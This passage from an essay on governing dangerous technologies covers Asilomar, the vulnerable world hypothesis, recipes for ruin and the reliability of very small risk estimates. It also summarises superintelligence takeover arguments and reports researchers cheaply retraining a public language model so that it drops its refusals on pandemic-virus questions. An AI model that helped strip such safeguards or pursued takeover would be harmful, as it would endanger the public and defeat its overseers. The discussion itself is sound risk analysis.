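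This history shows that scientists can stop work, agree on graded precautions and relax them later without losing the benefits, which have included new hormones and vaccines. It is weaker evidence that containment works against a serious danger, because the hazard was apparently small and the barriers probably never had to hold back an organism that could have caused an epidemic. The biologists also imposed restrictions before any harm had occurred and loosened them as reassuring evidence came in, whereas the argument from gradual adaptation usually involves waiting for harm and then tightening the rules.

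Several circumstances made agreement easier. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thought the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work, at some sacrifice to themselves, and had let reporters watch them argue. They also acted before a lasting opposition could form, and they preferred to write the rules themselves. Berg doubted that the same method would work for later disputes over embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops, which involve strong commercial interests and deep moral disagreements.

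The conference dealt only with accidents and left out biological weapons. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for such weapons, because it considered the 1972 treaty against them broad enough. The containment levels therefore offer little protection against someone who wants the organism to escape.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first conference. They discussed subjects including pathogens and biological weapons, AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, groups of participants drafted 27 "entreaties" over the next three months rather than a single joint statement. Each entreaty needed the support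 of only 10% of those attending.

One entreaty condemns biological weapons. Another deals with engineered organisms released on purpose, such as the nitrogen-fixing bacteria now on millions of acres of American farmland. The old laboratory containment levels do not fit these organisms, which have to be outdoors to be useful, so some participants suggested a parallel set of environmental safety levels. The entreaty on AI proposes graded levels of access to data, modeled on the laboratory levels, but its drafters warn that these would not be enough by themselves.

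Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the first meeting as a promise and the second as a request. In 1975 the scientists committed themselves to restraint, and the NIH could turn that commitment into rules. The 27 entreaties from the 2025 meeting mostly ask other people to act, and signing one binds nobody. In August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis that sorts the entreaties into six themes and tries to reconcile them, but a regulator would still have to decide which to adopt. The comparison is a little hard on the later meeting, because the scientists of 1975 had one main problem and mostly one funder, and a joint statement by 300 people on so many subjects might have contained very little.

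Some critics objected to scientists making these decisions at all. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that academics and campaigners signed an open statement questioning the meeting's democratic legitimacy and opposing self-regulation.

### Layers of containment

The NIH set the rules for recombinant DNA research. For technologies with many developers and no dominant funder, people who think the danger can be managed have proposed more general programs. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar suggest overlapping measures, starting with technical ones such as safety research and independent audits of AI systems. To these they add controls on scarce inputs, such as advanced chips, then government licensing and international treaties. They also want critics to help build the technology, and companies to report their failures openly, as airlines do.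 They think no single measure would be enough, so each has to make up for gaps in the others.

Suleyman told Axios in 2023 that people could keep control of AI because it depends on physical chips and fiber-optic cables, and because even a freely available model runs on a fairly well-policed internet. He said he would rather act too early and slow some innovation than regulate too late. In 2025 he said his goal was "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that remains under human control. But he also considers the spread of AI and synthetic biology inevitable. If so, limiting the supply of chips can only delay that spread, and his approach depends on what governments and developers do in the meantime. Of 213 AI experts surveyed for Axios, only 19% were confident that humans would stay in control.

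### Changing the order of invention

Bostrom proposed a different strategy in 2002, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. Nielsen uses long-range nuclear missiles to show how much the order can matter. They would threaten a country much less if it had built an effective missile shield before many other countries deployed them.

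In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish safety technologies, which make another technology less likely to go wrong, from defensive technologies, which limit the damage when it does. Their third category is substitutes, which provide a similar benefit with less danger, such as wind power in place of coal. A research funder who followed them might pay for better detection of new pathogens and broadly effective vaccines before supporting work that makes viruses easier to engineer.

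The funder has to know in advance which technologies will protect people. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and von Neumann also thought most first guesses about the effects of new technology were wrong. The strategy seems most promising for technologies that have almost no use in an attack, such as those that clean indoor air.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed a version of this view that he calls d/acc (defensive acceleration) in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He fears that any authority strong enough to contain dangerous technology could abuse its power, so he favors defenses that work without one, such as air filtration, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software. In a follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered what to do if superintelligence arrived before these defenses were ready. He suggested making people legally liable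 for the harm their AI does and, if that were not enough, building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. This is a large concession, because such a cut needs the central control he had hoped to avoid.

### Resilience and the pace of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the world faces such an emergency. They separate what AI systems can do from what people use them for. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but developers still have to turn it into products, and organizations have to change how they work before those products have much effect. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to learn.

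Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to restricting who may have powerful AI. They argue that restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone, and become harder to enforce as costs fall. An AI system also often cannot detect whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, depending on how it is used. Email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud than the system that wrote the message. They disagree on this with Suleyman, who favors restricting access.

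### Knowledge as the main protection

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit, provided they have the right knowledge. So if a disaster is physically possible to prevent, people need only learn how. Many dangers are unforeseen or, like a new natural disease, have nothing to do with technology. A society that stopped research to protect itself would have to face them with the knowledge it already had. Deutsch therefore considers slowing the growth of knowledge dangerous in itself.

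Knowledge helps attackers too. Deutsch replies that open societies are better at finding and correcting their mistakes, so they should learn faster than their enemies, as long as they keep learning. This is plausible for a long contest with many rounds, but less reassuring if an attacker has to succeed only once. His argument also shows only that an answer can exist, and he does not predict that people will always find it in time. The other programs are also most open to challenge on timing.

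### Whether small harms come first

People can adapt gradually to a dangerous technology only if they have warning, and with some technologies they get little. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Most people first learned of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits, did give a warning by trying several times to attack with sarin gas and other weapons in the 1990s. Its attacks killed dozens of people, but one historian Nielsen cites says police found enough sarin to kill over four million. Nielsen worries that AI could supply the competence such groups have lacked, in which case there might be no small-scale failures to serve as a warning.

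Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that organizations try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so mistakes should appear while they still do little harm. That is a fair reply about accidents, but attackers have no reason to start with something minor. Defenders can also say that a warning can come without a disaster. Berg's group stopped because of an argument, before anyone had fallen ill. More recently, biologists have considered mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. Nielsen reports that many of the scientists pursuing parts of this work explained the danger in *Science* and gave the work up. This second reply seems better to me, although it depends on few people being able to do the work and on their being willing to listen.

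### Whether the harm can be undone

People could take lead out of gasoline once they understood the damage, but they cannot recall an organism that is spreading by itself. The best answer from defenders of this view is to design safeguards in advance. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s were meant to die if they escaped. Buterin's computing brake would similarly let people halt development before a mistake became permanent.

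Neither method works in every case. Bacteria that farmers spread on fields have to survive there to be useful, and nobody can withdraw an AI model once strangers have copied it. In such cases Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which means accepting that the technology has spread and trying to limit what it can do. That is reasonable for fraud or a local outbreak, but it can't help after an existential catastrophe, so the defenses would have to stop the harm while it was still small.

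### Whether the response is fast enough

The NIH issued its guidelines 23 months after Berg's letter. The delay did little harm because researchers had stopped the experiments in question until Asilomar, and most of them depended on NIH money afterward. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates DNA sequences, had no such control over their users. They left the viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution, but Rice University reports that within a month of publication a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

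Defenders can reply that after a model is copied, somebody still has to obtain the DNA, make a working virus and release it to cause an epidemic, and each step gives others a chance to intervene. The AI entreaty of 2025 therefore asks for screening that can recognize dangerous sequences even when they are new. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption helps less here, because a small group of attackers does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganize.

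Superintelligence might shorten the remaining steps. Nielsen considers the objection that science needs slow observation as well as intelligence, so even an army of super-Einsteins might achieve surprisingly little. He agrees that some bottlenecks would remain but expects superintelligence to remove many others. Both sides are extrapolating, since nobody has observed such a system.

Nielsen also presents the defenders' long-run case. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have thought widespread ruin was certain. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. But he thinks it would be foolish to assume that governance will again improve quickly enough, particularly because a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against. In the worst case, which he calls a "dominant" recipe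 for ruin, a cheap and easy method of mass destruction would defeat almost any defense, no matter how early people began preparing it. The only protection might then be to suppress the research that leads to such a method.

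## The view that some dangers cannot be contained without giving up a great deal

Von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission who had worked on nuclear weapons, rejected this kind of selective suppression as a "pseudosolution" in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would stop the dangerous part. Harmful and useful techniques are so close, he wrote, that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Officials had tried to separate them by classifying military research, and he thought their success lasted perhaps half a decade. That may be long enough to stay ahead of a rival, but a ban on a catastrophic technology would have to last much longer.

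Such a ban would also have to cover the whole world, since any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. Von Neumann thought this requirement was circular, because an authority able to enforce the ban could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the technology so dangerous. He also doubted that people would accept restraint before a disaster, because even the Second World War had not turned them against industrial civilization.

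One of John von Neumann's examples was climate control. He thought a thin layer of colored matter could melt an ice field by reducing how much sunlight it reflects, and that such projects would cost about as much as building a railway system. The knowledge that let a country improve its harvests would also let it wage climatic warfare. Industrial societies had once expanded into new territory to relieve the tensions that technology created, but the effects of technology now extended across the whole Earth.

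Von Neumann still hoped that good day-to-day judgment would be enough, but his diagnosis can also support a harsher conclusion. If nobody can separate harmful technologies from useful ones, and judgment might fail even once, people may have to give up some of the useful ones.

### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued for this view in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Joy feared that the newer technologies would require little more than knowledge, so individuals could cause destruction that only states could cause before. He proposed relinquishment, which means giving up a technology or a line of research because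 of its dangers. He cited the American decision to renounce biological weapons as a precedent, and he wanted inspections and a code of ethics for scientists to support the new restrictions.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped alarm Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but wanted narrower limits, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He argued that a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and leave the work to people who ignored the law. He was somewhat reassured that defenders had kept computer viruses from doing lasting damage. That comparison is weak for biology, because deaths, unlike lost data, cannot be reversed.

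John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid argued that Joy had forecast how the technologies would develop but left out how society would respond. Nuclear power had once seemed certain to spread everywhere, but public opposition slowed it. Their argument is a good one for technologies that need investors, customers and permits, but it is less reassuring for a technology that a few people could use in secret, which was what Joy feared most.

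### The urn of inventions

Bostrom made this fear more precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

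Bostrom illustrates the idea with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

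In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he convinced the American government to close every physics department, the students and professors who lost their jobs would wonder why, some of them would work it out, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government could ban glass, but pieces of it would remain everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities had been destroyed, the government might search homes constantly and execute people for owning forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the knowledge survives to threaten any civilization that recovers.

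The energy in a nuclear bomb would not have made it expensive. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Real bombs are expensive for other reasons, which physicists in 1933 could not have foreseen.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

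1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

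Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. This is a much lower bar than existential catastrophe. He chose it because a disaster that bad would justify drastic prevention, and he describes a separate version of the hypothesis for existential risk. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable. Even if it is true, civilization could survive by leaving the default condition in time.

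### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilization:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, with global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that favor whoever strikes first | Global governance |
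| 2b | Very many people gain from an act that does slight damage, and the damage adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance, with policing if the acts are hard to observe |
| 0 | A hidden risk makes accidental devastation the default outcome | A collider experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | More caution, unless less careful people follow |

Type 2a does not require anyone to have unusual motives. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide nuclear missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to avoid retaliation by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other would. Type 2b may require only a small temptation, since Bostrom thinks half the world's population might take a harmful action that saved each of them less than 1% of their annual income.

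Type 0 covers only cases in which even people who coordinated well would go ahead, because they had misjudged the risk. Bostrom imagines that the Los Alamos physicists had found a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom counts that case as Type 2a, because rivalry would have caused the disaster.

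### The arithmetic of wide access

The risk in Type 1 depends on how many people have access to the technology. Suppose a million people could each cause ruin, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − 10^-6)^(10^6), or about 37%, so the yearly risk of ruin is about 63%.

This result depends mainly on the expected number of attempts, here one per year, which is the number of people multiplied by each person's probability. With 100,000 people instead of a million, the yearly risk falls to about 10%, and with 10,000 it falls to about 1%. Nobody has measured the individual probability. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but that is not an estimate of how many would act in any given year.

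The calculation also assumes that every attempt succeeds and that one success is enough to destroy a civilization. But most attackers may be incompetent, and a successful attack might destroy only a city. The calculation further assumes that attackers act independently. If they imitated one another and always came in groups of ten, an average of one attempt per year would mean one group about every ten years, so the chance of any attack in a given year would be about 10%.

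Police could reduce the risk, but they would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If they stopped 99% of attempts, the yearly risk would be about 1%, or about 63% over a century. To keep the century's risk near 1%, they would have to stop 99.99%.

Reducing the number of people who want destruction may help less than expected. In this example, halving that number lowers the yearly risk from 63% to 39%. But nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, Bostrom notes. One person might be able to kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could vary by a factor of thousands. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, which is a small part of that range. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce overall Type 1 risk by only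 5 or 10%.

### What it would take to be safe

Bostrom considers four general remedies. The first is to restrict technology. A complete halt is unrealistic and, by his definition, would itself be an existential catastrophe. He finds narrower restrictions more sensible. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for making bombs easier to build. Differential technological development could also gain some time, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defense.

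The second remedy is to change what people want. This could help with Type 2a, where a few more peaceful governments might make a large difference. It is much less promising for Type 1, where even one remaining attacker might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global economic output. Policing within each country cannot prevent a war between countries, so the world would also need an institution able to make states cooperate on the most dangerous problems.

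Bostrom warns that these measures carry serious dangers. Surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control private life. A world government could fall under the control of a harmful ideology and prevent anyone from trying an alternative. Better policing at home might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens.

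Bostrom doubts there would be time to act if people waited for a black ball to appear before accepting such risks. International agreements can take decades, and a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, whereas a scientific article and a blog post explaining how to misuse its findings could appear within the same week. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused, but he admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on.

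Bostrom concludes that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not claim that it outweighs the reasons against doing so. That caution is appropriate because the paper says little about the costs of these measures. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

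### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" is close to a Type 1 black ball. It is a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to cause a catastrophe. He knows of none, but he thinks people will probably discover some if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would lead to their discovery much sooner.

Nielsen argues in part that such a recipe could exist without anyone suspecting it. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium dust. A thin coating keeps the dust from reacting, and carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could start a fire that consumed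 everything in its path. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry. Still, the example shows how greater knowledge could turn a safe world into a dangerous one, though it does not show that the Earth is like this planet.

Nielsen acknowledges that this kind of claim is hard to test. Anyone who could describe a recipe for ruin in detail would have good reason to keep quiet, and any recipe that people can already describe doesn't need a superintelligence to discover it. These are fair reasons for the lack of public examples, but they also mean that their absence can never count against the claim. He therefore relies heavily on the intuition that nature contains many surprises, an intuition he thinks is more common among physicists and chemists than among economists.

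### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Much AI safety research tries to align AI systems, which means making them do what people intend. Nielsen thinks this misses the larger problem. An aligned superintelligence would still give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and that person might belong to a doomsday cult. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but others can often undo that training. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining a publicly available language model, which made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

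Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares alignment to making matches safe. Societies control fire mainly through measures outside the match, such as building materials, alarms and fire codes. The United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. He thinks the world needs similar protection against AI's discoveries, but companies have little reason to pay for it. They do pay for alignment, because customers prefer well-behaved products, and alignment makes AI spread faster.

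Nielsen allows for one exception, in which a single organization uses an aligned superintelligence to dominate everyone else, so that nobody can build a rival system. But this would be close to the unchecked world authority that Bostrom's critics fear. Otherwise, Nielsen's argument seems sound if recipes for ruin exist and many people can get access to superintelligence. If strong defenses turn out to be available, controlling AI would solve much more of the problem than he expects.

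### Superintelligence as the danger itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone without any human wanting it to. As *IABIED Book Review* summarizes the argument, aligning a superintelligence with human values is extremely difficult, and the first one would by default have strange values that leave no room for human survival. Even well-intentioned makers would fail because they lacked the skill. MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and it calls on governments to halt development.

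Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on several uncertain steps. Developers must build a superintelligence before they learn to align it, the failure must be severe, and it must be impossible to correct afterward. A probability above 90% requires high confidence that all of these will happen. Nielsen also finds such a takeover plausible, but treats it as one example of a recipe for ruin. A reliable method of alignment would therefore remove most of the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but would not prevent the other recipes for ruin that concern Nielsen.

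A halt would require the kind of worldwide enforcement that von Neumann thought impossible without a much more united world. It may be easier to enforce than a ban on glass and batteries, because developers now train the most powerful AI systems in large data centers that inspectors could find. That advantage would shrink if training became much cheaper.

### Whether safety measures can backfire

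Some philosophers accept that AI could destroy humanity but argue that safety measures might make the outcome worse. They assume that a serious failure will eventually happen whatever developers do, and that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail. Under these assumptions, safety measures that prevent early failures let developers keep building, so the system that finally fails will be more powerful. Similarly, a levee that stops small floods can encourage people to build houses where a large flood will destroy them.

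There is some evidence that safety work can speed up development. Nielsen points to a training method in which people rate a chatbot's answers and it learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method as a step toward alignment, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, which helped start a race among AI companies.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that failure is inevitable. If safety measures halve the chance of failure but triple the resulting damage, expected harm rises by half. If they increase the damage by only 50% instead, expected harm falls by a quarter. Also, once a system can kill everyone alive, making it more powerful can kill no more of them, while a delay gives them more years of life and more time to find a solution. The argument is more convincing about measures that hide small failures that people could have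 learned from.

### Governance as a danger

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Bostrom had said little about the dangers of stronger government because he considered them well known. Hanson objected that someone who looks for new and extreme reasons to want more governance should look just as hard for such reasons to want less. He feared that focusing on unlikely disasters would lead to bad policy, and he noted that policymakers had handled extreme forecasts about nanotechnology badly.

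Hanson also doubted the common claim that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because he had never seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared the destructive power of weapons throughout history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. This is good evidence against the claim that the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a future invention that might break the pattern. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has already begun to break it, though he offers a judgment rather than measurements.

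A related objection is that surveillance would damage the liberty on which progress depends. Scientists who know that officials are watching may avoid unpopular ideas, including some that could lead to better defenses. Nielsen takes this seriously and describes the bargain as safety from destruction in exchange for life "under Big Brother". He asks whether engineers could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats without giving the watchers much power. For instance, encryption might let a company check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without learning what the customer ordered. Such methods could work for a few well-defined dangers. It is harder to see how they would cover an unknown one, since no one could tell the system in advance what to detect.

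### Whether inventions are independent draws

The urn metaphor also leaves out that inventions depend on one another and that researchers often have some idea of what they will find. It implies a series of blind, independent draws, in which disaster would eventually come if the chance of drawing a black ball never fell. Bostrom concedes this and proposes giving the balls textures that hint at their color and connecting some of them with elastic bands, so that drawing one pulls out others.

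Nielsen goes further, arguing that there are so many possible technologies that people will never invent most of them, and that the ones they do invent depend on their ideas and institutions. A black ball could therefore exist without anyone ever drawing it. Whether an invention is a black ball also depends on what else people have, since a virus that would devastate one population might do little harm to an immune one. Nielsen therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could not have caused human extinction, but by 1960 they plausibly could.

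This weakens the claim that disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't necessarily make the world safer. Connections between inventions can spread danger as well as protection. A tool that predicts how changes to a virus affect its behavior would help people design treatments, but it could also give them many dangerous designs at once. To avoid a black ball, researchers would have to recognize the warning signs early and agree to stop. That would be difficult for people competing for wealth and fame, whom Bostrom compares to a "throng of scuffling prospectors".

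## Whether a very small calculated probability can be believed

The physicists who defended the colliders gave bounds on the probability of a catastrophe, such as 1 in 50 million, which nobody could check by counting disasters. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming that the report's own argument is sound. The overall probability also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely a catastrophe would be if it is.

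### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The rules of probability then give:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only one of these quantities that the report gives.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader allows only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, the reader still puts the chance of catastrophe at only one in a thousand. The first term of the formula, which covers a sound argument, is just under 10^-9. The second, which covers a flawed one, is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that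 the argument had been flawed.

This correction matters only when the reported probability is very small. An extra 0.001 percentage points makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%. Doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall.

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often arguments fail. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in every 100,000. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate should be higher still. But physics may be more reliable than medicine, and a safety report on a famous machine has more critics than an ordinary paper. One in a thousand is therefore a rough guess.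 Still, in the example, the guess would have to be a thousand times too high for the second term to be as small as the first.

Some very small probabilities can be believed. Lottery organizers can reasonably rely on chances below one in a million because they know exactly how the draw works and can check their figures against many past draws. People assessing a new machine don't know exactly how it will behave and have no long record to check their figures against.

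### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's account of gravity. The model applies it to a particular case, for instance by treating the Earth and an asteroid as the only two bodies that matter. The calculation works out what the model implies. All three must be good enough for the purpose, so even someone who is 99% sure of each should allow about a 3% chance that at least one has failed.

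Calculation errors are common even when people try hard to avoid them. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2% of the time. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A bug in a search routine in the Java programming language's standard library went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only in very long lists. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the error rate for a simple calculation. They also cite a finding that 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, though most of the mistakes were in rounding or copying, which makes the figure less alarming.

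Their main example of a model error is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands in March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout killed a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat that was outside the closed area. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. The designers understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Checking the arithmetic again would not have revealed this omission. According to *The Black Hole Case*, a second test, Castle Romeo, was about three times as powerful as predicted for the same reason.

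Physicists at Los Alamos had also calculated that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. An error as large as Bravo's would have exceeded the smallest safety factor in that calculation, but not the far larger margin in the amount of fuel required.

Theory errors are the hardest to guard against. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. Its actual age is about 4.6 billion years. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which warms the Earth from inside, so no reviewer at the time could have told him what was missing.

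### Errors in the collider arguments

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues, who had put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of running RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the bound, though the chance of disaster is smaller because most errors would leave the Earth safe. The real risk is within the bound only if the chance of disaster given an error is below about 1 in 1.5 million.

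People can also misread a correct calculation. *The Black Hole Case* recounts that Dar and colleagues called it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out that this did not follow. Their upper bound on the risk, 2 × 10^-9 per year, adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so their figures allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth during such a run.

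In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a more basic flaw involving the observer selection effect. Observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Even if a typical region of space were sterilized every 10,000 years, the few survivors would find no such catastrophe in their own past. The Earth's long history is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it appears. RHIC had been running for about five years before they published this correction.

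For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the survival of objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have kept their normal form for 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars that are more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay needed another argument, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would destroy us as soon as we could see it. If such bubbles were frequent, few regions would last long enough to form planets late in the history of the universe, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom took a model of when habitable planets form and multiplied the number at each date t by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. A planet that formed as late as the Earth would then be very improbable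 unless τ was large, and they excluded values below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

They rounded this to at most one catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven review had suggested that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, so they divided that rate by 1,000 and put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 per year.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a fundamental error in the first version of this correction. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it forms, so its formation date gives no information about the rate. The factor e^(−t/τ) is justified only for a catastrophe that would also have prevented the planet from forming, and a passing strangelet would not remain in the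 area for billions of years to do that. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in their revised paper, where they needed the formation date only for vacuum decay. The factor makes sense in that case because a bubble permanently ruins the region it fills.

Kent's objection to the last step still seems to apply. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, nature's rate is only 10 times that of accelerators, which would weaken the bound from 10^-12 to 10^-10. Both figures are tiny, but it matters that an expert correction to a safety argument contained a serious mistake of its own.

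### Independent layers

A second argument helps if it could still be right when the first is wrong. Suppose that each of three arguments has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single mistake would invalidate all three, the chance that they all fail can't be lower than 1 in 1,000, however many similar arguments we add.

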